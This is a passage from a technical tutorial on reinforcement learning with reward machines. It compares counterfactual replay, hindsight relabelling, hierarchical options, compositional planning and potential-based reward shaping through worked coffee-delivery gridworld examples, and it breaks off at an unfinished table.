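QRM and CRM differ when they use neural networks. QRM trains one network per machine state, whereas CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as part of its input. Updating CRM's network for one stage therefore also changes its predictions for the others. This may help when stages have something in common, such as how to avoid a wall, but the network also has to represent very different behaviour for the same position in different stages. In Water World, Toro Icarte and colleagues needed a larger network for CRM to perform about as well as QRM. CRM's network had three layers of 1,024 units, while each of QRM's had six layers of 64.

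CRM is much easier than QRM to add to existing software. The program only has to put extra experiences, each with its machine state, into the replay buffer that DQN already trains from. The same works for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joint. Toro Icarte and colleagues report no QRM results for such tasks because they were unsure how to combine QRM with DDPG. QRM also needs a separate network for each ordinary state, which is a drawback for large machines. The task of running ten errands in any order would require 1,023 networks.

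### Relabelling goals instead of stages

Hindsight experience replay (HER), which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, also learns from a step as if the task had been different. It applies to tasks where the agent must reach a goal that the policy takes as input. Suppose a robot has to push a block to point g but leaves it at point h. HER stores the episode a second time with h as the goal. The same movements now count as a success, and the agent can learn from them how to reach other points nearby.

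HER replaces the goal in an experience with one that the agent did reach, so it always produces some successful examples. CRM keeps the task and replaces only the stage, so a step that would not earn a reward in any stage produces only unrewarded counterfactual experiences. However, Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine can describe tasks that a goal state cannot, such as reaching a place without touching certain objects on the way, or running back and forth indefinitely. They see an advantage in HER too, because its policies can generalise to goals that did not occur in training.

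*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Its goals are pairs of an environment state and a DFA state. It copies each recorded trajectory once for every DFA state, recomputes the stages and rewards in each copy, and applies HER to every copy, using the last pair reached as the new goal. With |Q| DFA states, this gives 2|Q| artificial versions of the trajectory.

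Olivieri and colleagues tested CRM combined with HER on continuous-control tasks, including driving a simulated car through a car park. CRM alone worked well with more complex automata but helped little when the goal was hard to find. The combination was the best method or close to it in every task, and the only one that learned to succeed in one of the hardest. This fits the difference described above, since HER supplies successful examples when none of the stages has produced one.

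### When sharing helps

CRM makes rewards less rare only if the agent, while in one machine state, is likely to take a step that would be rewarded in another. The office task meets this condition because an agent without coffee can reach the office by chance.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed two tasks for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints, that differ in how useful steps from one stage are for learning another. In one task, the robot runs back and forth between points A and B and receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap. While trying to reach B, it may stumble back to A, and that step is useful for learning the stage in which A is the target. CRM was the most effective method on this task.

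In the other task, the robot has to pass B, C, D and E and then reach F for a reward of 1,000. Every other step brings only a small penalty for using force. The points lie along a line, so by the time the robot reaches F, it has passed the others and the real machine is already in its last stage. Before then, no stage gives a positive reward, so the counterfactual experiences don't show where the reward is. CRM still helped a little but was unreliable. Learning each stage as a subtask with its own reward worked better, because the robot then received a signal at every point.

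Sharing steps between stages also helps little if knowing how to act in one stage doesn't help the agent act in another. In a game with two separate levels, for instance, steps from the first level never reach the places where the agent has to act in the second.

### The price of a large machine

Tabular CRM makes |U| updates per environment step, where |U| is the number of ordinary machine states, while Q-learning on the product makes one. Each update requires one machine transition and a maximum over the |A| actions, so the computation per step is proportional to |U| × |A|. If the machine's size is exponential in the length of the formula, the computation per step is too.

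With neural networks, memory use also grows. In Water World, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the baseline a replay buffer of 50,000 experiences and trained it on 32 of them per step. For CRM, they multiplied both numbers by |U|. The table lists the resulting settings for machines from earlier sections.

| Task | Ordinary machine states | Experiences per training batch | Experiences in the buffer |
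|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | 2 | 64 | 100,000 |
| Water World, Task 8 | 15 | 480 | 750,000 |
| Water World, Task 7 | 26 | 832 | 1,300,000 |
| All ten Water World tasks together | 77 | 2,464 | 3,850,000 |
| Ten errands in any order | 1,023 | 32,736 | 51,150,000 |

The fourth row matters because an agent that learns several tasks at once generates counterfactual experiences for every state of every task's machine.

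The baseline adds one experience per step and draws 32, so it uses each experience about 32 times before the buffer discards it. CRM adds |U| experiences per step, so it has to draw 32 × |U| to use each one as often. It also needs a larger buffer, because a buffer of 50,000 would hold only the last 48 steps of the errand task. A program could save most of the extra memory by storing each environment step once, with its label, and computing the counterfactual versions when it draws the step for training, but it would still need the larger batches.

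In the errand task, most of CRM's updates change nothing at first. Suppose all values start at 0 and the agent completes errand a₃. Errand a₃ is still to be done in 512 of the 1,023 ordinary states, but only the state in which the other nine errands are complete receives the reward. That state's value rises, and the other 1,022 values stay at 0. Later, value spreads from that state to the 511 others in which a₃ is still to be done, and CRM becomes more useful.

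When the errands lie along a corridor, CRM updates all the ordinary states, although the agent can reach only 11 of the 1,024. Updating only the states reached so far avoids this wasted work. The updates do not depend on each other, so a program can also run them in parallel. The remaining computation matters more when real steps are fast. A thousand table updates take little time compared with one movement of a physical robot, but not compared with one step in a simulated gridworld.

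### Counterfactual replay for tasks that never end

CRM needs a finite deterministic machine, which rules out formulas such as F G y, "reach the yellow zone at some point and stay there forever". *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) extends the method to all of LTL using the limit-deterministic automata from the previous section. The automaton for F G y has a waiting state 0, an accepting state 1 that the agent can choose to jump to, and a failure state 2. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in state 1.

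For Q-learning, the method stores one experience per automaton state after every step, as CRM does. It also stores every possible jump as a separate experience. A jump changes only the automaton state, so the program can generate these experiences without acting in the environment.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy according to the total reward that follows each action, so for these methods Voloshin and colleagues relabel whole trajectories rather than isolated steps. The program keeps the recorded movements, starts the automaton in a different state, and recomputes all later automaton states from the labels. It then adds copies that each have one jump, inserted at a point where the automaton allows it. For F G y and a trajectory of T steps, this gives three copies without a jump, one for each starting state, and about T copies with a jump. This lets the agent learn from a single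 trajectory when it would have been right to jump.

Voloshin and colleagues compared each learning algorithm with and without the extra data and found a clear benefit in every environment except a driving simulator. They describe CRM's counterfactual samples as a special case of their method, limited to finite LTL expressions and discrete actions. However, CRM is not limited to discrete actions, since it also ran on HalfCheetah, where the actions are continuous forces.

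### Choosing which experiences to generate

Generating every counterfactual experience becomes impractical when the machine's state includes more than the task stage. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines, so the full set would cover every clock value and every possible delay as well as every machine state. The method keeps only clock values within a fixed distance (typically less than 5) of the actual ones, and only delays that would allow a transition in the alternative state. This limits the number of experiences but does not rank them by how much the agent could learn from each.

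With an ordinary reward machine in a random environment, keeping only the counterfactual experiences that earn a reward would bias the values, even though most of the others change nothing at first. Corazza and colleagues note that their method chooses which DFA states to update before the environment produces the next state, so the outcome of a step cannot affect which updates the agent makes.

If a shortcut leads an agent with coffee into the office half the time and onto a decoration the other half, its true value in u₁ is 0.5. An agent that learned only from the rewarded outcomes would estimate that value at 1 and prefer the shortcut to a safe route that reaches the office on the fourth step and is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73.

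## How does the machine divide a task into subtasks?

CRM learns one policy for the whole task. Toro Icarte and colleagues also propose hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), which treats each edge of the machine as a subtask. The agent learns a short policy for every edge, such as the one from "no coffee" to "coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses the next edge. Each subtask has its own reward, so the agent gets feedback before it completes the whole task. But the best policy for one edge may leave the agent in a bad position for the next.

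### One option per edge

The short policies are options, a concept that Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, still uses them as its main formalism. An option has three parts:

- the initiation set I, which contains the states where the agent may start the option
- the policy π, which chooses actions while the option runs
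- the termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state.

HRM has an option ⟨u, v⟩ for every pair of machine states where some label takes the machine from u to v. The agent can start the option in any environment state as long as the machine is in u. The option stops when the machine leaves u, for v or any other state, or when the episode ends. Because the machine stays in u while the option runs, the option's policy needs only the environment state as input.

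The machine for delivering coffee and mail together has four ordinary states: nothing fetched (u₀), only coffee (u₁), only mail (u₂) and both (u₃). Without the ban on broken decorations, this machine gives HRM nine options. Five lead to a new state: getting coffee first, getting mail first, getting mail after coffee, getting coffee after mail, and reaching the office with both. The other four are self-loops, one for staying in each ordinary state.

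While option ⟨u, v⟩ is learning, it receives the machine's ordinary reward plus

- a bonus r⁺ if the step takes the machine from u to v
- a penalty r⁻ if the step takes the machine from u to a state other than u or v.

Self-loop options receive neither r⁺ nor r⁻. As in CRM, the agent uses every step to update all the options, including those that start in machine states other than the current one. The table shows one step onto a coffee cell, with r⁺ = 1 and r⁻ = −1.

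| Option | Subtask | Machine state after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨u₀, u₁⟩ | Coffee first | u₁ | 1 |
| ⟨u₀, u₂⟩ | Mail first | u₁ | −1 |
| ⟨u₁, u₃⟩ | Mail after coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| ⟨u₂, u₃⟩ | Coffee after mail | u₃ | 1 |
| ⟨u₃, end⟩ | Office with both | u₃ | 0 |

In three of the rows, the machine leaves the option's starting state, so the update target is the reward alone. In the other two, the target also includes γ times the option's own best value in the next cell.

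The two coffee options can learn different routes. In u₀, stepping on the mail cell takes the machine to u₂ and brings the penalty, so the agent learns to walk around that cell under the "coffee first" policy. In u₂, the agent already has the mail, so it can walk straight across.

The higher policy chooses among the options that start in the current machine state. Suppose it chooses ⟨u, v⟩ in cell s, and the option runs for k steps with machine rewards r₁, …, rₖ and ends in cell s′ and machine state u′. The agent then moves the value q(s, u, v) towards

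r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ maxᵥ′ q(s′, u′, v′)

or, if the task or the episode has ended, towards the same sum without the last term. The bonus and the penalty do not appear here, so the higher policy learns from the real task reward. It also depends on the cell, which means the agent can fetch coffee first from one side of the building and mail first from the other. If the agent steps on the mail cell by accident while heading for coffee, the option ends and the higher policy chooses again from u₂.

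### Leaving out useless options

Toro Icarte and colleagues do not train all of these options. They leave out the options that lead to bad terminal states, and they leave out the self-loops because no optimal higher-level policy in their environments needs one. With the ban on broken decorations, the coffee-and-mail machine has an extra edge from each ordinary state to failure. That brings the total to 13 options, of which they train only the five useful ones.

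To drop the self-loops, the designer has to know that staying in a machine state is never the best choice, which cannot be determined from the edges alone. Staying is the best choice under the LTLf specification (1 : G ¬d), which gives a reward of 1 for every step without a breakage. The agent always earns this reward on a self-loop, and the only other edge leads to failure, so pruning would leave the agent with no options.

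The designer also has to know which terminal states are failures, and that failing is never worthwhile. If every step gives a negative reward and the office is far away, an agent might get the highest return by breaking a decoration immediately to end the episode. Pruning rules out that policy, as the designer may want.

Even after pruning, a large machine has many options. The machine for ten errands in any order has 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 edges between different states, if each errand has its own cell. HRM would update a value for each edge after every step, making five times as many updates as CRM. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar method in which options for the same propositional formula can share a policy. Ten policies are then enough for the errands, and three (coffee, mail and office) for the coffee-and-mail task. However,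 a shared coffee policy cannot both avoid the mail cell in u₀ and ignore it in u₂.

### Why HRM can settle on a worse policy

Suppose the office building has two coffee cells and the task is only to deliver coffee. The near coffee is 3 steps from the agent and 10 steps from the office. The far one is 5 steps from the agent but only 4 from the office. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on step n is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ at the start.

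| | Near coffee | Far coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for the whole task | 3 + 10 = 13 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Value of the whole task | 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 |
| Value for the coffee option, with r⁺ = 1 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 |

The coffee option ends at either coffee cell and receives the same bonus at both, so its best policy is to go to the near coffee. The agent therefore earns 0.28 when it could have earned 0.43. A larger bonus would not help, because it multiplies both values in the last row by the same factor. Further training would only make the agent choose the near coffee more consistently. The higher policy can't correct the mistake either, since "fetch coffee" is the only useful option in u₀.

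Toro Icarte and colleagues use a similar example to explain why HRM may converge to a suboptimal policy even when it stores its values in tables. CRM avoids this problem because its target for the step onto a coffee cell includes the value of delivering the coffee from there, which is 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 at the near coffee and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 at the far one.

Finishing a subtask by the shortest route can also make the agent fail the whole task. If episodes ended after 12 steps, an agent that fetched the nearer coffee would not reach the office in time. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (Xu and Fekri, 2022) describes a similar task, in which an agent has 12 moves to collect wood, then a diamond and then an axe. There are two places to collect wood, and going to the closer one makes it impossible to finish within the limit.

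Giving the two coffee cells separate propositions, c₁ and c₂, doesn't by itself fix the coffee task for HRM, because both propositions still lead from u₀ to u₁ and HRM has only one option for each pair of machine states. The machine would also need two copies of u₁, one for each coffee cell, so that the higher policy could choose between them. Minimisation would merge the copies, so in this case a machine larger than the minimal one gives a better policy.

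### Planning over reusable options

In *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021), the agent learns one option per subgoal instead of one per edge, which avoids the need for extra machine states. With c₁ and c₂ as separate subgoals, the agent has an option for each coffee cell, and a planner can compare the full routes.

The method first separates what the agent has to achieve from what it has to avoid. It turns the first part into an automaton and the second into costs in the environment. For each subgoal, it then learns an option that the agent can start anywhere and that stops only at the subgoal. It also records two quantities for every option o and starting state s:

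- Rₒ(s), the expected discounted reward while the option runs
- Tₒ(s′ | s) = Σₖ pₒ(s′, k) γᵏ, where pₒ(s′, k) is the probability that the option ends in s′ after k steps.

Finally, it computes the value of choosing option o in automaton state f. If no outside events affect the task, this is

Q(f, s, o) = R_F(f) Rₒ(s) + Σₛ′ Tₒ(s′ | s) V(f′, s′)

where f′ is the automaton state after reaching s′, V(f′, s′) is the value of the best option there, and R_F(f) is a weight for the current stage. If each step costs 1 and γ = 1, going to the far coffee first has a value of −9 and going to the near one −13, so the planner chooses the far coffee.

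A new task with the same subgoals requires repeating only this last calculation. In Araki and colleagues' experiments, this took 10 to 50 planning steps and no new experience. HRM's options are less reusable because each one belongs to an edge of a particular machine. But the logical options learn what to avoid during training, so a new ban may require training them again.

Araki and colleagues prove that under certain conditions their method performs as well as the best policy on the product MDP. The most restrictive condition is that each subgoal must correspond to a single environment state, which is why the two coffee cells need separate names. If every environment reward is also negative and the episode ends only when the task is complete, the agent does best to finish the task.

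With a robot arm, the subgoals were spherical regions, so the condition did not hold. QRM, the comparison method, took about ten times as many training steps as the logical options but eventually earned a higher return. Araki and colleagues suggest that QRM could learn to swing the arm through one region in a way that helped it reach the next. QRM was slower partly because it received a reward only at the end of the task, while each option received one at its subgoal.

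### Planning with success rates

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presents DiRL, which uses a specification language with operators for reaching a region, staying safe, doing one task after another and choosing between tasks. DiRL translates a specification into a graph without cycles, in which vertices are regions and edges are subtasks. It then chooses a path through the graph based on how likely the agent is to complete it.

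In one example, an agent has to go to either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then to the top-right room. A wall blocks the direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right room, but the graph does not show it. Suppose the agent reaches the bottom-right room with probability 0.95 and gets from there to the top-right room with probability 0.10. For the route through the top-left room, the two probabilities are 0.80 and 0.90. An agent that always chose the easiest next subtask would go through the bottom-right room and succeed with probability 0.095, compared with 0.72 through the top-left room.

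DiRL gives each edge a cost of −log P, where P is the success rate of its policy. Adding the costs along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can search for the most reliable route. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It selects the unprocessed vertex with the lowest path cost so far, and stops if this vertex completes the task.
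2. It runs the policies along that path to find out where in the region the agent arrives.
3. It trains a policy for each outgoing edge, starting from those arrival states.
4. It estimates the success rates of the new policies.

DiRL therefore trains an edge's policy only when the search needs that edge's cost, and it trains the policy from the states where the policy will actually start. If the search returns a path with cost c, an agent following that path completes the task with probability at least e⁻ᶜ. Jothimurugan and colleagues do not guarantee that this path is the best one, because an edge's cost depends on how the agent reached the edge's first vertex.

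In Jothimurugan and colleagues' 16-room environment, the number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph, while the other methods, including HRM, could handle at most the two simplest of five specifications. DiRL had the advantage of assuming that the agent can restart from any state it has already visited. This is easy in a simulator but not with a physical robot, although the researchers suggest rerunning the learned policies to reach the required states.

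Planning over regions also leaves the coffee problem unsolved. If one region contains both coffee cells, DiRL trains the coffee policy only to reach the region, so the training doesn't favour the far cell. DiRL then follows the same sequence of edges from every state in the region, even if the best plan depends on the state.

### Training an option on what comes next

Xu and Fekri instead train the option for each subgoal with the sequence of later subgoals as an additional input. When the agent reaches the first subgoal, the update uses an estimate of the return from completing the rest of the sequence from that state. In the coffee example, the option for "coffee, then office" would learn from values of about 0.39 at the near coffee and 0.73 at the far one, instead of the same bonus at both, so it would learn to go to the far coffee.

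Given a new formula, the method lists every sequence of subgoals that satisfies it and picks the one with the highest predicted return. Listing every sequence works for short tasks, but the ten errands have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. DeepLTL's policy also takes a whole sequence of labels as input, so its route to the first label can depend on the later ones. As with other neural policies shared between tasks, neither method is guaranteed to find the best route.

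### Combining skills with "and", "or" and "not"

The subtasks described so far cannot always be combined within a single stage. For example, a robot that has learned to go to a button may pass through a blue region that it now has to avoid. Learning a separate option for every condition a stage could require soon becomes impractical, because three propositions already give 2^(2³) = 256 different Boolean conditions.

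*Skill Machines*, by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, learns a value function for each proposition and combines these functions arithmetically. Each function Q(s, g, a) estimates the return from action a in state s for every possible goal g, where a goal is the set of propositions that are true when the agent stops. The combinations are

- A or B: max(Q_A, Q_B)
- A and B: min(Q_A, Q_B)
- not A: (Q_max + Q_min) − Q_A

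Here Q_max is the value function for a task in which every goal earns the highest reward, and Q_min is the value function when every goal earns the lowest. To handle constraints, the state also records whether the agent has broken any, so reaching the button through a blue region is a different goal from reaching it without entering one.

For a new task, the method plans over the reward machine alone, chooses the most valuable edge in each machine state, and combines the learned functions to follow that edge while avoiding edges that lead to failure. In the office gridworld, 11 functions trained once for 100,000 steps were enough for all four test tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the resulting policy completes the task if the agent can satisfy every edge's condition from any environment state, which a one-way door could prevent. They also assume that actions have predictable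 outcomes.

The policy may still be inefficient. Each skill is optimal only for its own stage, so the agent goes to the near coffee, as with HRM. The choice of edge can be worse than HRM's because the reward machine contains no distances. In the coffee-and-mail task, fetching coffee first and fetching mail first both take three edges, so planning gives no reason to prefer either order, whereas HRM's higher policy can take the agent's position into account.

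Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use the combined skills as a starting point for further learning. The agent scores each action by the larger of two values, γ times its new task-specific value and 1 − γ times the value from the combined skills, and picks the action with the highest score. The agent relies on the skills at first, and Q-learning can then converge to an optimal policy for the whole task.

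### When the machine itself is too restrictive

A machine that requires an unnecessary order or method can also force the agent to take a poor route, and even CRM then finds only the best policy that the machine allows. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by building the machine from every plan that could achieve the goal.

A maximally permissive reward machine is built from a planning domain, a list of high-level actions with their preconditions and effects. In a Minecraft-like example, the agent can build an iron bridge from wood and iron at the factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at the toolshed. Each bridge has a partial-order plan, which specifies only the necessary order, so the agent can collect the two materials in either order but must have both before it uses the factory or toolshed. A machine based on one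 of these plans rewards only one type of bridge. The maximally permissive machine covers both plans, so an agent that has collected wood can still collect iron or grass, whichever is closer.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy for the permissive machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy for a machine built from any single partial-order plan. If the planning domain includes everything relevant to the goal, the policy is also optimal for the original environment. If the domain left out the toolshed, for example, the machine could not reward a rope bridge. In their experiments on three tasks, agents with the permissive machine earned more reward than agents with a single-plan machine.

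Finding all the plans can take exponential memory in the worst case, but Varricchione and colleagues expect this to be manageable because planning domains usually have few actions. Alechina and Logan also list a 2026 paper in which Varricchione and colleagues find a strategy by model checking, an automatic search through an abstract model of the environment, and convert that strategy into a reward machine.

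HRM's options are just as short-sighted with a permissive machine. If the agent chooses the rope bridge, its grass option still takes it to the nearest grass, even if another patch is right next to the toolshed.

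## How can automaton states supply intermediate rewards?

HRM's bonuses can make the agent settle on the wrong coffee cell, and so can a bonus in the reward machine itself when the agent uses CRM. In the building with two coffee cells, suppose the agent earns 1 for delivering coffee and γ = 0.9. The route through the far coffee is then better, worth 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 compared with 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 for the route through the near coffee. If the agent also earns 2 for fetching coffee, the near route becomes better, worth 2 × 0.9² + 0.9¹² ≈ 1.90 compared with 2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ ≈ 1.74. Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are best.

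### The shaping theorem

The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. They also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some MDP. A given bonus may still be harmless in a particular building. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for coffee would leave the far route the better choice, but the designer would have to know the distances to be sure.

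The theorem works because the potentials cancel. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general form for an episode of N steps:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

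The last term is the same for every policy, because the agent's actions cannot affect where it starts. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) is 0 if the final state has potential 0, and it shrinks towards 0 if the episode never ends and γ is below 1.

In the product MDP, the potential can depend on the machine state. Suppose u₁ (has coffee) has potential 2, every other state has potential 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent then gains 1.8 for fetching coffee, loses 0.2 on each further step it carries the coffee, and loses 2 when it delivers it. These amounts cancel after discounting, so the near coffee no longer has an unfair advantage.

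### Two potentials from the machine

A designer can choose potentials by hand, or a program can compute them from the automaton. Camacho, Chen and colleagues did the latter in 2017 and 2018 for planning in a known MDP. Camacho and colleagues later described one of these potentials as based on the smallest number of transitions from an automaton state to an accepting one. In the coffee task, that distance is 2 without coffee and 1 with it. If the potential is minus the distance and γ = 0.9, the agent earns an extra 1.1 for fetching coffee and 1 for delivering it. It also earns an extra 0.2 for each step that the machine stays in the state without coffee, and 0.1 for each step that it stays in the state with coffee.

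Distances do not reflect the size of the rewards. Suppose a machine lets the agent choose between delivering coffee for a reward of 1 and delivering mail for a reward of 5. An agent with coffee and an agent with mail are both one transition from the end, so they get the same potential.

In 2019, Camacho and colleagues proposed computing the potential by value iteration instead. The program treats the reward machine as a small MDP in which the labels are the actions. It starts with v(u) = 0 for every machine state and repeatedly applies

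v(u) ← max over labels σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

until the values stop changing. For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, the first pass gives v(u₁) = 1, because the label {o} earns 1 and ends the task. The next pass gives v(u₀) = 0.9, because {c} leads to u₁. Terminal states keep the value 0. In the machine with coffee and mail, the two states would have values of 1 and 5. The method works only for simple reward machines, because it has no environment states or actions to give to a general reward function.

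The resulting value v\* is optimistic because it is calculated as if the agent could produce any label on the next step, with a coffee cell and the office always one move away. No policy in a real building can do better than v\*, and most do much worse. From the starting cell in the two-coffee example, the best route is worth 0.43, while v\* is 0.9. The potential is also the same in every cell during one stage, so the agent can't use it to tell which way the coffee is.

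### The coffee task with γ = 0.9

Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same method, and both papers set Φ = −v\*. The potentials are therefore −0.9 without coffee, −1.0 with coffee and 0 in the terminal states. The table also shows the shaping rewards for Φ = v\*, which neither paper uses.

| Step | Task reward | Shaping, Φ = −v\* | Shaping, Φ = +v\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet, machine state unchanged | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
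| Fetching coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Has coffee, machine state unchanged | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Delivering coffee | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The minus sign looks wrong at first. Fetching coffee earns nothing extra, and breaking a decoration earns almost as much as a delivery did before shaping. But Φ at the start is −0.9 and the terminal potentials are 0, so shaping raises every policy's return from the start by exactly 0.9:

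- An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step earns 0.9 instead of 0.
- An agent that wanders forever without coffee earns 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.9² × 0.09 + …, which is also 0.9.
- An agent that fetches the far coffee on step 5 and delivers it on step 9 earns about 0.31 before the coffee, 0.16 while carrying it and 0.86 on delivery. This makes 1.33 instead of 0.43.

Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that the agent has an incentive to fetch coffee because waiting earns 0.1 with coffee and only 0.09 without it. This incentive disappears over a whole episode, because an agent that never delivers earns 0.9 in total whether or not it fetches coffee. Shaping can therefore change the agent's behavior only while its value estimates are still wrong.

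### Why the minus sign can help

The effect on an agent that is still learning depends on its initial q-values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with values Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. On their first update, the first agent's error is

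r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

The second agent has Φ(s′) and Φ(s) in its q-values instead of its reward, so both agents compute the same error and change their values by the same amount at every step. Their values therefore continue to differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so both agents rank the actions identically. They also explore identically if they use a common rule such as taking the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one otherwise. The same equivalence holds for CRM, because each of its counterfactual updates is an ordinary Q-learning update.

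This result may explain why a negated potential could speed up learning, although the papers on reward machines do not use it. The table lists the initial values, first for u₀ and then for u₁, that would have the same effect without shaping. Its second row starts from 2, as in the gridworld experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues.

| Initial q-value | No shaping | Φ = −v\* | Φ = +v\* |
|---|---|---|---|
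| 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.9 and −1.0 | 0.9 and 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 2.9 and 3.0 |

The highest possible true values are 0.9 in u₀ and 1.0 in u₁. With an initial value of 2, using the minus sign is like starting at 1.1 and 1.0, which is still optimistic but much closer to the true values. The plus sign would move the starting values further from them.

If every value in an area starts out equal and the agent finds no reward there, each update with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 multiplies a value by 0.95. A value then falls below 0.43, the value of the far-coffee route, after 19 updates if it starts at 1.1, 30 if it starts at 2, and 38 if it starts at 2.9. Real updates do not happen evenly, so this rough calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

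With initial values of 0, the minus sign would have the opposite effect, making the agent behave as if it expected every move without coffee to be worth −0.9. Breaking a decoration is worth 0, so the agent would prefer that move and keep making it until it learned something better. Wiewiora warns that when values start too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal at all. With the plus sign, the agent would effectively start at 0.9 and 1.0, the best optimistic values that v\* can provide.

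A program that stores values in a table therefore does not need shaping rewards. It can add the potential to the initial values once, as Wiewiora recommends. Neural networks are harder to initialise this way, and shaping with the minus sign did not help in the experiments that used them. This may be partly because their outputs usually start near 0, where the minus sign makes the agent pessimistic. Repeating those experiments with +v\* would be a simple test of this explanation.

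### Terminal states

The cancellation in the theorem leaves γᴺΦ(s_N), so the potential of the final state can change the optimal policy. Grześ gives an example with two actions, each of which ends the episode. One earns 0 and leads to a state with potential 1,000, while the other earns 100 and leads to a state with potential 10. After shaping, the first action earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ, so shaping makes the worse action optimal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

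Giving all terminal states the same potential removes this preference for one ending over another, but it can still encourage the agent to finish early, even by failing. For example, if they all had potential 5 and γ were 0.9, ending on the first step would add 4.5 to the return, while ending on the tenth would add only 1.74. Grześ therefore sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops.

This also applies when a time limit stops the episode while the machine is in an ordinary state. With Φ = −v\*, if a program leaves the potential at −0.9 or −1.0 on the last step, the return is slightly higher for running out of time without coffee than with it. The same state can keep its usual potential when the episode continues.

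So the designer cannot use a terminal potential to discourage failure without changing the task. Suppose the shortcut from the CRM example leads into the office with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, and onto a decoration otherwise. The shortcut is then worth 0.8, more than the safe route's 0.73. If the failure state had potential −1, the shortcut would lose 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and be worth only 0.62, so the agent would choose the safe route. The designer may well prefer that, but an explicit penalty in the reward machine would make the change to the task easier to see.

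A failure state that does not end the episode can have any potential. Suppose it has potential −10 and loops to itself. An agent that breaks a decoration while carrying coffee loses 8 on that step but then earns 1 on every later step, so the discounted shaping rewards still add up to 1.0, as they did with a terminal failure state. The early loss discourages a learning agent from breaking decorations but does not change the optimal policy. However, the agent spends the rest of the episode in a state where it can no longer complete the task.

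The same rule may explain why shaping slowed HRM in the experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, who were not certain of the cause. An option ends when the machine changes state, but the potential of the new state is usually not 0. If the coffee option learns from the shaped reward and gets a bonus of 1 for coffee, fetching coffee on step 5 is worth 0.97, while breaking a decoration is worth 0.9. Without shaping, the two values are 0.66 and 0. Shaping still leaves coffee as the better choice but cuts the difference to about a tenth, so the option may take longer to learn to fetch it.

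### Rewarding progress directly

Potential-based shaping cannot help if the task is impossible. If the office is locked, every policy has an original return of 0, so all policies still have equal returns after shaping. The agent has no reason to fetch the coffee, even if its owner would prefer a half-finished task to nothing. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping so that the agent gets as far through the task as it can.

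Their method also uses a distance to acceptance, but the length of a transition depends on the share of labels that trigger it. A transition triggered by half of all labels has length 1, and one triggered by a quarter has length 2. The "progression" reward is the amount by which a step reduces the distance, provided the machine can never return to the earlier state. The "hybrid" reward also penalises each step on which the machine state stays the same.

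Kwon and colleagues show with an example that both rewards can lead to the wrong policy. An agent has 25 steps to collect an orange and a blue flag in either order without touching a yellow one. The table compares three policies with γ = 0.9, with an added column for an ordinary reward of 1 on completion.

| Policy | Completion reward | Progression | Hybrid | Progression after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
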